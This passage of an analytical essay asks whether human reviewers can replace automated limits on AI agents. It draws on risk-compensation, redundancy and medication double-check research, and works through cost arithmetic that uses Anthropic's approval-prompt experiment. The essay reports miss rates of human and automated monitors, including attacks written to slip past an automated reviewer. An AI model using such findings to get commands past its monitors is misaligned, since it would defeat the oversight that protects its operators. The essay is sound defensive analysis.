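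Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. They often defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. In experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, people used a risk score to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so trained judges might do better, but Green also cites studies of officials that found similar problems.

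The second objection is that oversight requirements legitimize flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then nobody has to establish whether the algorithm was suitable. The official is also easy to blame if something goes wrong, as the Uber operator was.

The evidence for this second objection is more limited. Some policies permit an algorithm and also require oversight, but this does not show that officials would have rejected the algorithm without the oversight. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case provides more direct evidence. The court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that made it kept its method secret. The court thought that letting the score determine the sentence would raise constitutional problems, and it relied on judges to weigh the score against other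 factors. The judge's discretion was clearly one reason the court accepted a tool that the defendant could not fully examine, though the court had other reasons, including the defendant's ability to check some of the information behind the score.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before adoption. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. His proposal would prevent an agency from using an untested reviewer to excuse a poor tool. The NRC similarly requires evidence about operators before a plant can credit them.

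### Whether human judgment is worth requiring anyway

One reply to Green is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, defends a role for human judgment on grounds of individual justice, the principle that decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits. A model generalizes from past cases, but a person can notice that an applicant's income fell because of a serious illness and decide that it should not count against them, even if the model never had that information.

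This is a good reason to have a person decide, but only if the reviewer has the time and freedom to consider the case. It is also a reason to keep the rights to an explanation and a challenge when a person decides, because an applicant who does not know why the lender refused them cannot tell the lender which circumstances matter.

Another reply is that poor review is an enforcement problem, and that regulators can specify good review and audit it. The UK and California criteria are attempts to specify it. For auditing, Data Protection Report described a 2019 ICO proposal that organizations monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system. If those reviewers could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, their decisions might legally count as solely automated.

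Courts can also examine human review. Uber drivers challenged decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. The case shows that a decision can count as automated even if a person reviewed it, but also that drivers may need years of litigation to establish this.

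Auditing whether reviewers meet the criteria is harder than writing the criteria. A high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate for an agent's prompts, does not show whether the reviewer read the files. An auditor could learn more by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer corrects. Neither the UK nor the California criteria require this test. They cover whether reviewers have the necessary knowledge, information and authority, and whether they consider the case, but not how many errors they catch. Anthropic's testers had the authority to refuse commands but still missed most of the dangerous ones.

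Green's argument is therefore strongest against laws that relax other duties because a reviewer is qualified. It is much weaker against laws like the AI Act that mostly keep those duties in place, because the other safeguards still apply if the reviewer performs poorly.

### Do organizations add reviewers to escape duties?

These laws give organizations a reason to add reviewers, and advisers have pointed this out to them. An article in the National Law Review tells businesses that sufficient human involvement lets them avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities". A UK article, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, gives employers a choice between providing the safeguards and adding a meaningful reviewer. Neither article suggests faking the review, and the laws allow organizations to choose real human review, but both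 articles treat a reviewer as an alternative to other protections.

There is also evidence that organizations overstate how much their people decide. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about job applicants. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO thought employers might be underestimating what their tools did, so the problem seems to be at least partly misunderstanding.

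Surveys that rely on organizations' own descriptions may therefore understate automation. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a finding that only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement and organizations label them "decision support". In a separate survey of businesses using AI, 84 percent said they checked its output and 67 percent reported significant checking. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt that all of this checking would meet the ICO's criteria.

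New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces their discretion in hiring, but lets them judge whether their own software does. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the rest may have decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters had enough discretion, while others may not have used such software or may have ignored the law. The researchers could not tell from the outside which explanation applied.

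There is little evidence that organizations add reviewers specifically to escape duties. Establishing this would require a company's internal records or a change in staffing timed to a new law. The lobbying in California and the Dutch case do show that businesses value the exemption and that at least one has relied on its reviewers in court to claim it.

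## Whether added protection makes people take more risk

Some laws let organizations drop safeguards once a person makes the decision. People may also drop safeguards without such permission, just because they feel safer. This behavior, known as risk compensation, would explain why a developer who approves every command gives the agent an administrator's credential, or why Uber restricted automatic braking in a car that had an operator. Most of the research is on drivers, and the main dispute is over how much of the added safety they offset by taking more risk.

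### How much safety drivers give back

In the 1960s the United States began requiring carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975) used earlier accident data to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, then compared his estimate with the actual number of deaths. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

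Peltzman assumed that drivers want both safety and what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A seat belt makes a fast drive less likely to kill the driver, so the driver has less reason to slow down. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the theory does not predict how much faster people will go.

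One way to express the loss is as a share of the benefit that engineers would expect if nobody changed how they drove:

share given back = 1 − (actual reduction in deaths ÷ expected reduction)

Suppose a device is expected to cut deaths by 25 percent but cuts them by only 15 percent. If drivers' behavior accounts for the whole difference, it has offset 1 − 15/25 = 0.4, or 40 percent, of the expected benefit, which is partial compensation. If deaths do not fall at all, the offset is 100 percent, or full compensation.

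Peltzman's result implies that drivers took enough extra risk to fully offset the added protection. He also found that deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians, which fits his theory, because faster driving endangers pedestrians and seat belts don't protect them.

Other researchers disagreed. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation but thought the benefit of the equipment far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no compensation. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*,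 found a substantial compensating effect but could not measure it precisely.

According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found that drivers compensate to some extent for added protection by taking more risk, but those tests relied on aggregate data. Total deaths also rise and fall with traffic, drinking and the economy, so a small change is hard to attribute to drivers feeling safer.

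Studies of seat belt laws have the same weakness, but they show who might be harmed if drivers respond to belts by taking more risk. In Britain, Harvey and Durbin found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent after the 1983 law, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the United States, Evans and Graham found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. This was close to what engineers had predicted, so Evans and Graham rejected the idea that riskier driving cancels out the full benefit of belts. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, cyclist deaths rose by 14.3 percent.

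Vrolix describes two experiments that measured how people drove. In one, people drove go-karts around a track with and without a seat belt, and those who started without one sped up after they put it on. In the other, Dutch drivers who did not normally wear belts drove faster on a freeway when the researcher made them wear one. The experiments can't show how many deaths the extra speed would cause, but they are better evidence than death totals that feeling protected changes how people drive.

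### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept, and change their behavior until the two match. If better brakes make driving feel safer, drivers speed up or pay less attention until the risk is back where it was. According to the theory, only measures that change the target, such as rewards for avoiding crashes or penalties for unsafe driving, can reduce accidents permanently.

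Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year as drivers got used to the change. This is decent evidence that people take more care when a road feels dangerous. We can learn little from it about safety equipment, because the switch did not give anyone new protection.

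Wilde's theory is also hard to test. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, objected that Wilde did not explain how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. If a new rule permanently reduces deaths, a defender of the theory can reply that the rule must have lowered the target. A defender could say the same about Evans and Graham's seat belt results, which otherwise count against the theory.

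### Taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory, which predicts that such brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

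The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to manoeuvre suddenly. In another year of data from the same company, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

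Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of people who chose different cars. The change in driving style is convincing. The accident results are consistent with full compensation but do not prove it, because a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit. Taxi drivers may also gain more than most people from arriving sooner.

Anti-lock brakes can also fail to reduce accidents for reasons other than risk-taking. In data from five American states, Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind, most likely because they stopped faster than the cars following them. The net effect was close to zero, which could have happened without anyone driving less carefully. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely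 to hit a moving car in front, which suggests that their drivers followed more closely or drove faster.

Researchers in Oslo filmed taxis on the route to the airport to measure how closely they followed the car in front. Taxis with anti-lock brakes kept an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 90 kilometres per hour, that is about 15 metres closer.

### Cyclists with helmets

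By contrast, most studies of bicycle helmets do not support the idea that wearers take more risks. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same British laboratory. One measured how closely drivers overtook a cyclist, rather than the cyclist's own behavior. The other measured risk-taking by how far people inflated a balloon on a computer screen.

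The case against compensation is weaker than the count of 18 to two suggests. Most of the studies compared people who wore helmets with people who did not, and cautious people may be more likely to wear one. For example, one American study found that helmet wearers had 52 percent lower odds of being at fault in a crash. Differences in who wears helmets probably explain this result better than any effect of helmets on how people ride.

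Only three studies observed the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues judged that none of them supported risk compensation. In one, people who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while people who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers did not count the slower riding as support because the theory is about what happens when people put a helmet on. That seems too strict, since regular wearers may have adapted to their helmets years earlier. But the result for people who were not used to helmets is good evidence that putting one on does not immediately make people ride faster.

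A later review of meta-analyses, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, could not determine whether any effect of helmets on behavior increases or reduces injuries. It concluded that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any such effect. After New South Wales, Australia, made helmets compulsory, helmet use among older teenage and adult cyclists rose from 25 to 77 percent, and cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often. Some studies do find compensation, including one cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet.

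### When people compensate

James Hedlund, an American road safety researcher, proposed four conditions in 2000 that help explain the contrast between brakes and helmets. People are more likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure, when it affects how they act or feel, when they have something to gain from changing their behavior, and when nobody stops them from changing it. Elvik added that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make injuries less severe.

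Better brakes meet all of these conditions, because a driver notices them at the first hard stop and can use them to save time. A helmet, by contrast, does not help anyone ride faster. Racing drivers have an even stronger reason to use a safety improvement to go faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged because drivers became more reckless.

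Airbags fit the pattern less well. They protect people only once a crash has begun, so under that pattern drivers should take little extra risk because of them. But American researchers compared insurance claims for the same car models before and after airbags became standard, and found that injury claims rose relative to other cars in two of the four yearly comparisons and did not change in the other two.

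If the four conditions also apply to software, approval prompts should encourage more compensation than backups do. A user sees the prompts constantly, wants the work done quickly and can often widen the agent's permissions in a few seconds. A backup is easy to forget until something goes wrong. Hard limits set by an administrator would reduce compensation because users cannot change them. These are predictions from road research, and none of the driving or cycling studies tested them.

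People can also compensate by paying less attention. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the versions researchers tested around 2000 could not detect stationary objects. In a simulator, drivers using it reacted late to a queue of stationary cars and hit it more often than drivers without it, even though the researcher had told them about this limitation. In another simulator study, four of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed.

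This raises an objection to keeping a sandbox alongside a reviewer, because the reviewer may read prompts less carefully knowing that the sandbox is there. A team should not assume that a reviewer will perform as well with a sandbox as without one. But the sandbox is just as strict with a reviewer present. Even if the reviewer stops paying attention, the agent cannot leave the sandbox unless somebody approves it. Removing the sandbox to keep the reviewer alert would give up a dependable safeguard for an uncertain improvement in a much less dependable one.

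### Designers who are not protected themselves

Drivers who speed up because of better brakes save time but put themselves in danger. Designers who remove a spending cap because a reviewer checks each payment get fewer complaints about blocked work, but someone else loses the money if the reviewer makes a mistake. Wilde's theory therefore explains little about designers, who face no personal danger that they could bring back to a target level.

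The closest parallel in the road research is the increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths after seat belt laws. If drivers caused that increase by taking less care, they benefited from driving faster while other people bore part of the harm. Economists call a related problem moral hazard, which arises when one party has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another, as when insured drivers take less care because the insurer will pay for the damage. Moral hazard describes a software vendor's position better than risk compensation does.

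Designers might compensate more than drivers do, because they have less to lose personally. But they might compensate less, because they make decisions over weeks instead of seconds, colleagues can object, and their employer may be liable for the harm.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied a choice closer to the designer's in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People forecasting students' test scores for money could rely on their own judgment or use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two points as when they could adjust them by 10.

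This suggests that even a little control makes people much more willing to rely on an imperfect system, and that they care surprisingly little about how much control they get. A designer might accept an unreliable agent because somebody can click "deny", without asking how much that person will catch. But the experiment does not show that people would remove a safeguard. The participants were users, nobody else was at risk, and choosing the model was usually a good decision because it forecast better than they did.

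Neither these experiments nor Yan's trial of permission rules tested designers. A direct test would give similar engineering teams the same agent to deploy, tell half of them that a person will approve every action, and compare the permissions the two groups grant. The evidence about designers discussed so far comes from their decisions and documents. For example, Anthropic's setup guide requires isolation for an unattended agent but not for one whose user reviews every action.

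### How extra guards can backfire

Organizations can lose the benefit of a safeguard even if no individual feels safer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He identified three ways in which redundancy, meaning extra components that do the same job, can backfire:

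- **Shared failures.** One fault can disable every component at once. Each new guard also adds a chance of hiring someone who will help the attackers.
- **Shirking.** People make less effort when they believe others will do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** An organization that feels more secure takes on more dangerous work.

The design researcher Don Norman gave an example of each of these in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that contained all of them. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because switches were upside down. If engineers add a second limit detector to a machine, operators become willing to run it past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem.

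The last example is very close to control substitution, since the operators stop respecting one safeguard because another exists, but Norman offered no data for it. He was also guessing when he suggested that fewer reviewers might have caught the fault in the Genesis spacecraft. As a fourth problem, Norman added that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work. Developers who turn off approval prompts may be doing the same thing, whether or not they feel safer.

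Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, replied that Sagan had shown only that more guards might backfire. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), he showed how much the result depends on an assumption about shirking. Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard.

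If each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The assumptions then give these results:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
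| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, security peaks at two guards and collapses at six. Bunn thought this implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that six guards are useless. There was no public data to settle the matter. Bunn also argued that extra guards might improve each other's performance. Some American guards had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force could also require two guards for any task in which a single traitor could cause a disaster.

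Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. The guards know when they are being tested, so the results may not reveal shirking, but testing would still be better than choosing a curve by intuition.

A team that adds a second reviewer has fairly good reason to expect a benefit, even if each reviewer then takes less care. If one reviewer working alone catches 75 percent of problems, two do worse only if each catches less than 50 percent, which would take a lot of shirking. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to miss the same problems, much of the gain could disappear. A team that adds a reviewer but removes an automated limit can't expect the same benefit, because it still has only one safeguard.

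### What the simulation found

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three problems into a computer simulation of a country that hires guards whenever security seems too low. Shared failures made the policy backfire. A larger guard force gave terrorists more chances to infiltrate it, and administrators responded to the resulting fall in security by hiring still more guards.

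Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse, but it did not make the policy backfire on its own. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that with twice the normal number of guards, each would be 55 percent as effective, so the whole force would be only 10 percent stronger.

Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire either. The simulated administrators added risky facilities when security seemed good, but when it fell, they stopped building and used the existing facilities less. These cutbacks even softened the effect of infiltration at first. Over a longer period, though, the administrators kept expanding until the system had no margin left, and infiltration then reduced security no matter how weak the terrorists had been at the start.

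Ghaffarzadegan assumed in the simulation that administrators overcompensate, so its results are not evidence of whether real administrators do. In the model, they expand risky facilities by 15 percent a year when there is no shortfall in security. The simulation does show that overcompensation need not cancel the benefit of a safeguard if the people in charge notice when security falls and cut back. Noticing is easy in the model, because the administrators' view of security follows the true level with a delay of about six months.

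If a team gives an agent wider permissions because a reviewer is present, the comparable response would be to narrow them again when the reviewer starts missing things. The team can do this only if someone measures what the reviewer misses. Uber's managers seldom watched video of their operators, so they were in a much worse position to notice such lapses than the administrators in the simulation.

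### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals provide a practical test of shirking because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. If each nurse relies on the other, the second check could add little or even make errors more likely.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. Nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks their hospital required, but the two checks were rarely independent. Usually the first nurse primed the second, for instance by saying what the answer should be. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed double-checking did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

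When nurses double-checked without being required to, however, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020). The nurses may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to worry about that dose. But the study was observational, so they may also have chosen to double-check when errors were already less likely.

Older research does not show a large benefit either. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The 29 percent reduction amounts to fewer than one error per 1,000 medications, and the original researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let a single nurse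 check medicines that had previously needed two. The hospital recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, but those numbers are far too small to show that single-checking was equally safe. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

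These results fit shirking but do not prove it. A second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer may make an honest effort and still be led to the same answer. The two checks would then not be independent, and telling nurses to try harder would not fix that. Having the second nurse calculate the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer would help more.

The psychologist James Shepperd's explanation of why people make less effort in groups suggests other remedies. In *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (1993), he argues that people do less when they see no value in contributing, when their effort seems to make no difference to the result, or when contributing is too much of a burden. All three could apply to the second nurse. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists heavy workloads, frequent interruptions and the belief that a check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses do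 not follow double-checking rules. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse thought independently.

For AI agents, the equivalent of a primed check is an approval prompt that shows the agent's own explanation of why a command is safe. The hospital evidence suggests that a reviewer who starts from that explanation may add much less protection than a reader of the approval log would assume. None of these studies found significantly more errors with two nurses than with one, so they do not support the stronger claim that a second check makes matters worse.

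### Losing a layer without noticing

Drivers can feel when their brakes are better, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was concerned with organizations that lose protection without anyone noticing. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), he argued that people at work constantly look for ways to save effort, while managers press them to save money. Each adjustment may be sensible, but together they move the organization toward the edge of what is safe, although campaigns for a safety culture push the other way.

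Rasmussen's example was the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Truck companies had routinely overloaded the ship, passenger managers had allowed too many passengers aboard, and a shipyard had added heavy equipment, which all made the ship less stable. Others had moved it to a route with a different harbour and put its crew under time pressure. Each was trying to make their own part of the business efficient, and none could easily see how the others had affected the ship's margin of safety.

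This differs from the usual reading of the Swiss cheese model, in which holes line up by chance. Rasmussen wrote that court reports on several disasters, including Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, showed organizations drifting toward an accident under pressure to cut costs, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. If so, combining the safeguards' past failure rates will underestimate the danger, because the same pressure may be weakening all of them. For example, a company that needs faster releases might loosen its agents' permissions in the same month that it gives its reviewers less time.

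Layered defenses make the drift harder to notice. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarizes Rasmussen's argument that when a system has several safeguards, a single violation usually has no visible effect. The other safeguards prevent an accident, so people conclude that the violation was harmless. The defenses can decay this way for years until an ordinary variation in the work causes an accident.

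This can happen without any risk compensation. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of making one dangerous request in a given year, and its reviewer would catch half of such requests. If the team removes the automated limit that used to block these requests, the team still has a 75 percent chance of getting through the first year without an accident. It also saves time, because the limit no longer blocks legitimate work. The team could easily conclude that the reviewer is a good replacement and remove the same limit from its other agents.

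Rasmussen's argument therefore weakens the reassuring part of Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. The simulated administrators cut back when they saw security fall, but a real team may not notice a fall until the reviewer approves a request that should have been rejected. To find out sooner, the team would have to test the reviewer with dangerous requests that cannot do harm, as Anthropic did in its experiment on approval prompts.

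## Working out when a person can replace an automated limit

A team that tests its reviewer with harmless copies of dangerous requests learns what share the reviewer misses. That share does not settle whether the reviewer can replace an automated limit, because a team can live with many misses if dangerous requests are rare or their effects are cheap to undo. The harm to expect over a year is:

expected harm = dangerous attempts × miss rate × loss per miss

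If an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions a year, its safeguards miss 10 percent of them and each miss costs $10,000, the expected harm is 20 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $20,000 a year.

The team can calculate the expected loss for the limit alone, the person alone and both together, then add the cost of the reviewer's time and of wrongly blocked safe work. If people are likely to give the agent wider permissions once the limit is gone, the calculation for the person alone has to use the larger number of attempts and the larger loss. Replacing the limit makes sense only if the person alone still has the lowest total.

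### Misses in the 1,053-command experiment

In Anthropic's experiment, testers and an automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands. The results give miss rates for all three arrangements, with the automated reviewer representing the limit.

The costs in the table are invented, based on 20 dangerous and 20,000 ordinary commands a year, a loss of $10,000 for each dangerous command missed, and staff time at $60 an hour. People take 16 seconds to review each command, the median for the plainest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. The automated reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary commands, its rate in Anthropic's earlier tests, and each wrong block wastes five minutes.

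| | Automated reviewer alone | People alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands missed, of 1,053 | 116 | 910 | 110 |
| Miss rate | 11.0% | 86.4% | 10.4% |
| Expected harm per year | $22,000 | $172,800 | $20,900 |
| Review time | None | $5,300 | $5,300 |
| Wrongly blocked work | $400 | Unknown | At least $400 |
| Total | $22,400 | At least $178,100 | At least $26,600 |

Replacing the automated reviewer with people multiplies the misses by about 7.8. The $400 saved in blocked work is trivial beside the extra harm.

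Adding human reviewers to the automated one isn't worth it at these prices either, since they prevent about $1,100 of harm a year but take $5,300 of time. They would be worth keeping if each miss cost more than about $47,000, so a team whose agent can reach a valuable production database might sensibly pay for both.

The table also assumes that the agent's permissions stay the same. Suppose the team gives the agent a broader credential because people now approve every command, and this doubles the number of dangerous attempts and triples the average loss. The expected harm is then about 47 times what it was with the automated reviewer alone (7.8 × 2 × 3).

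The ratio of 7.8 would not carry over to other limits. The automated reviewer is a model, not a hard limit, and it let 11 percent of these commands through. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the user can still leave auto mode and run them. A working blocking rule misses almost none of the actions it covers, so almost every miss by the person who replaces it would be new harm. A person could easily do better on actions outside the rule, since the rule misses all of them.

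Miss rates also depend on the test. The automated reviewer missed 12 percent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research wrote to defeat it, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

The amount of wrongly blocked work is often the hardest term to estimate. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the automated reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. A team would have to review a sample of its own denials to estimate how many were mistaken.

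### Safeguards that miss the same commands

People caught 13.6 percent of all the commands, but only six (5.2 percent) of the 116 that got past the automated reviewer. They missed the other 110. If their misses had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, they would have missed about 100.

Six is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. Still, chance alone would produce so few catches in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. The most likely explanation is that some commands were harder for both people and models to recognise as dangerous.

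Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at tasks in places such as nuclear plants, has a standard way to handle this. Its best-known method, THERP, dates from 1983 and assigns each pair of actions a degree of dependence, *a*. If *k* is the chance that the second action fails when the two are unrelated, its chance of failing after the first has failed is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

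THERP sets *a* at 0 for no dependence, 5 percent for low, about 14 percent for moderate, 50 percent for high and 100 percent for complete dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these values never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They rearrange the formula to calculate *a* from counts:

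*a* = (*m* − *wk*) ÷ (*w*(1 − *k*))

Here *w* is the number of times the first action failed and *m* is the number of times both failed. In Anthropic's data *w* is 116, *m* is 110 and *k* is 0.864, so *a* is about 62 percent, somewhat above THERP's "high". This means people's catch rate was about 62 percent lower than usual on the commands the automated reviewer had missed. The estimate is based on six catches, so anything from about 20 to 80 percent is plausible. THERP was also written for two human actions, so applying it to a person and a model is an extension.

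Yang and Park had even less evidence. They studied student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. They estimated degrees of dependence from 20 to 100 percent for eight pairs of actions, but each estimate came from only one or two runs in which both actions failed.

Analysts who have no counts can look for what the two failures have in common. NRC guidance by Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, lists five factors: the same system, the same location, the same people, closeness in time, and the same procedures. For example, a developer who writes an agent's blocking rules and also answers its prompts meets the "same people" factor.

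Dependence led to only ten extra misses in Anthropic's experiment because the testers caught so little anyway. It weakens good safeguards more. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. With high dependence, the second reviewer misses 55 percent of what the first missed, so together they miss 5.5 percent.

A team can decide which safeguard to remove without the formula by counting what each one catches that the others miss. In Anthropic's experiment, removing the automated reviewer would lose 800 catches, and removing the people would lose six.

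### An invented case that favours the person

The same arithmetic can support replacing a limit. Suppose an online shop has an agent that archives listings for discontinued products, and a rule stops it from archiving anything that has sold in the last 90 days. Each month the rule blocks 40 requests, of which four are mistakes and 36 are correct. Staff must archive those 36 listings by hand, which costs about $10 each.

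The shop's manager offers to approve the 40 requests instead. Each prompt shows the product's name, its recent sales, and the agent's reason for archiving it. The manager knows the stock. If the manager wrongly approves a request, the shop loses about $150 in sales before somebody notices and restores the listing with one click.

| Per month | Rule | Manager | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes that go through | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
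| Expected harm | $0 | $150 | $600 |
| Wrongly blocked work | $360 | $10 | $0 |
| Review time | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Total | $360 | $180 | $600 |

The manager is the better choice despite missing a quarter of the mistakes, because the rule blocks nine proper requests for every mistake. Keeping both would not help, since the rule would still block those proper requests whatever the manager decided.

The answer holds only if the manager's miss rate is below 55 percent, the point at which the two options would cost the same. At 86 percent, the miss rate of Anthropic's testers, the manager would cost about $550 a month, and the shop should keep the rule.

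It also depends on the agent's work staying the same. If staff trusted the manager's check and told the agent to tidy the entire catalogue, it might make 12 mistakes a month instead of four. The harm alone would then be $450, more than the rule cost.

### Why a spending cap is harder to replace

The shop's rule and its manager both catch bad requests, so the shop can compare them directly. A cap instead reduces the loss from each bad request that gets through, so a person who replaces it must miss far fewer bad requests to make up for the larger losses.

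Suppose a supervisor approves an agent's refunds and misses 10 percent of the improper ones. A cap limits each refund to $200, so an improper request costs the company $20 on average. The company then removes the cap because the supervisor checks everything, and improper refunds grow to $20,000 each. To keep the average at $20, the supervisor's miss rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent. Few people could manage that, and showing it would take about 3,000 test requests with no misses.

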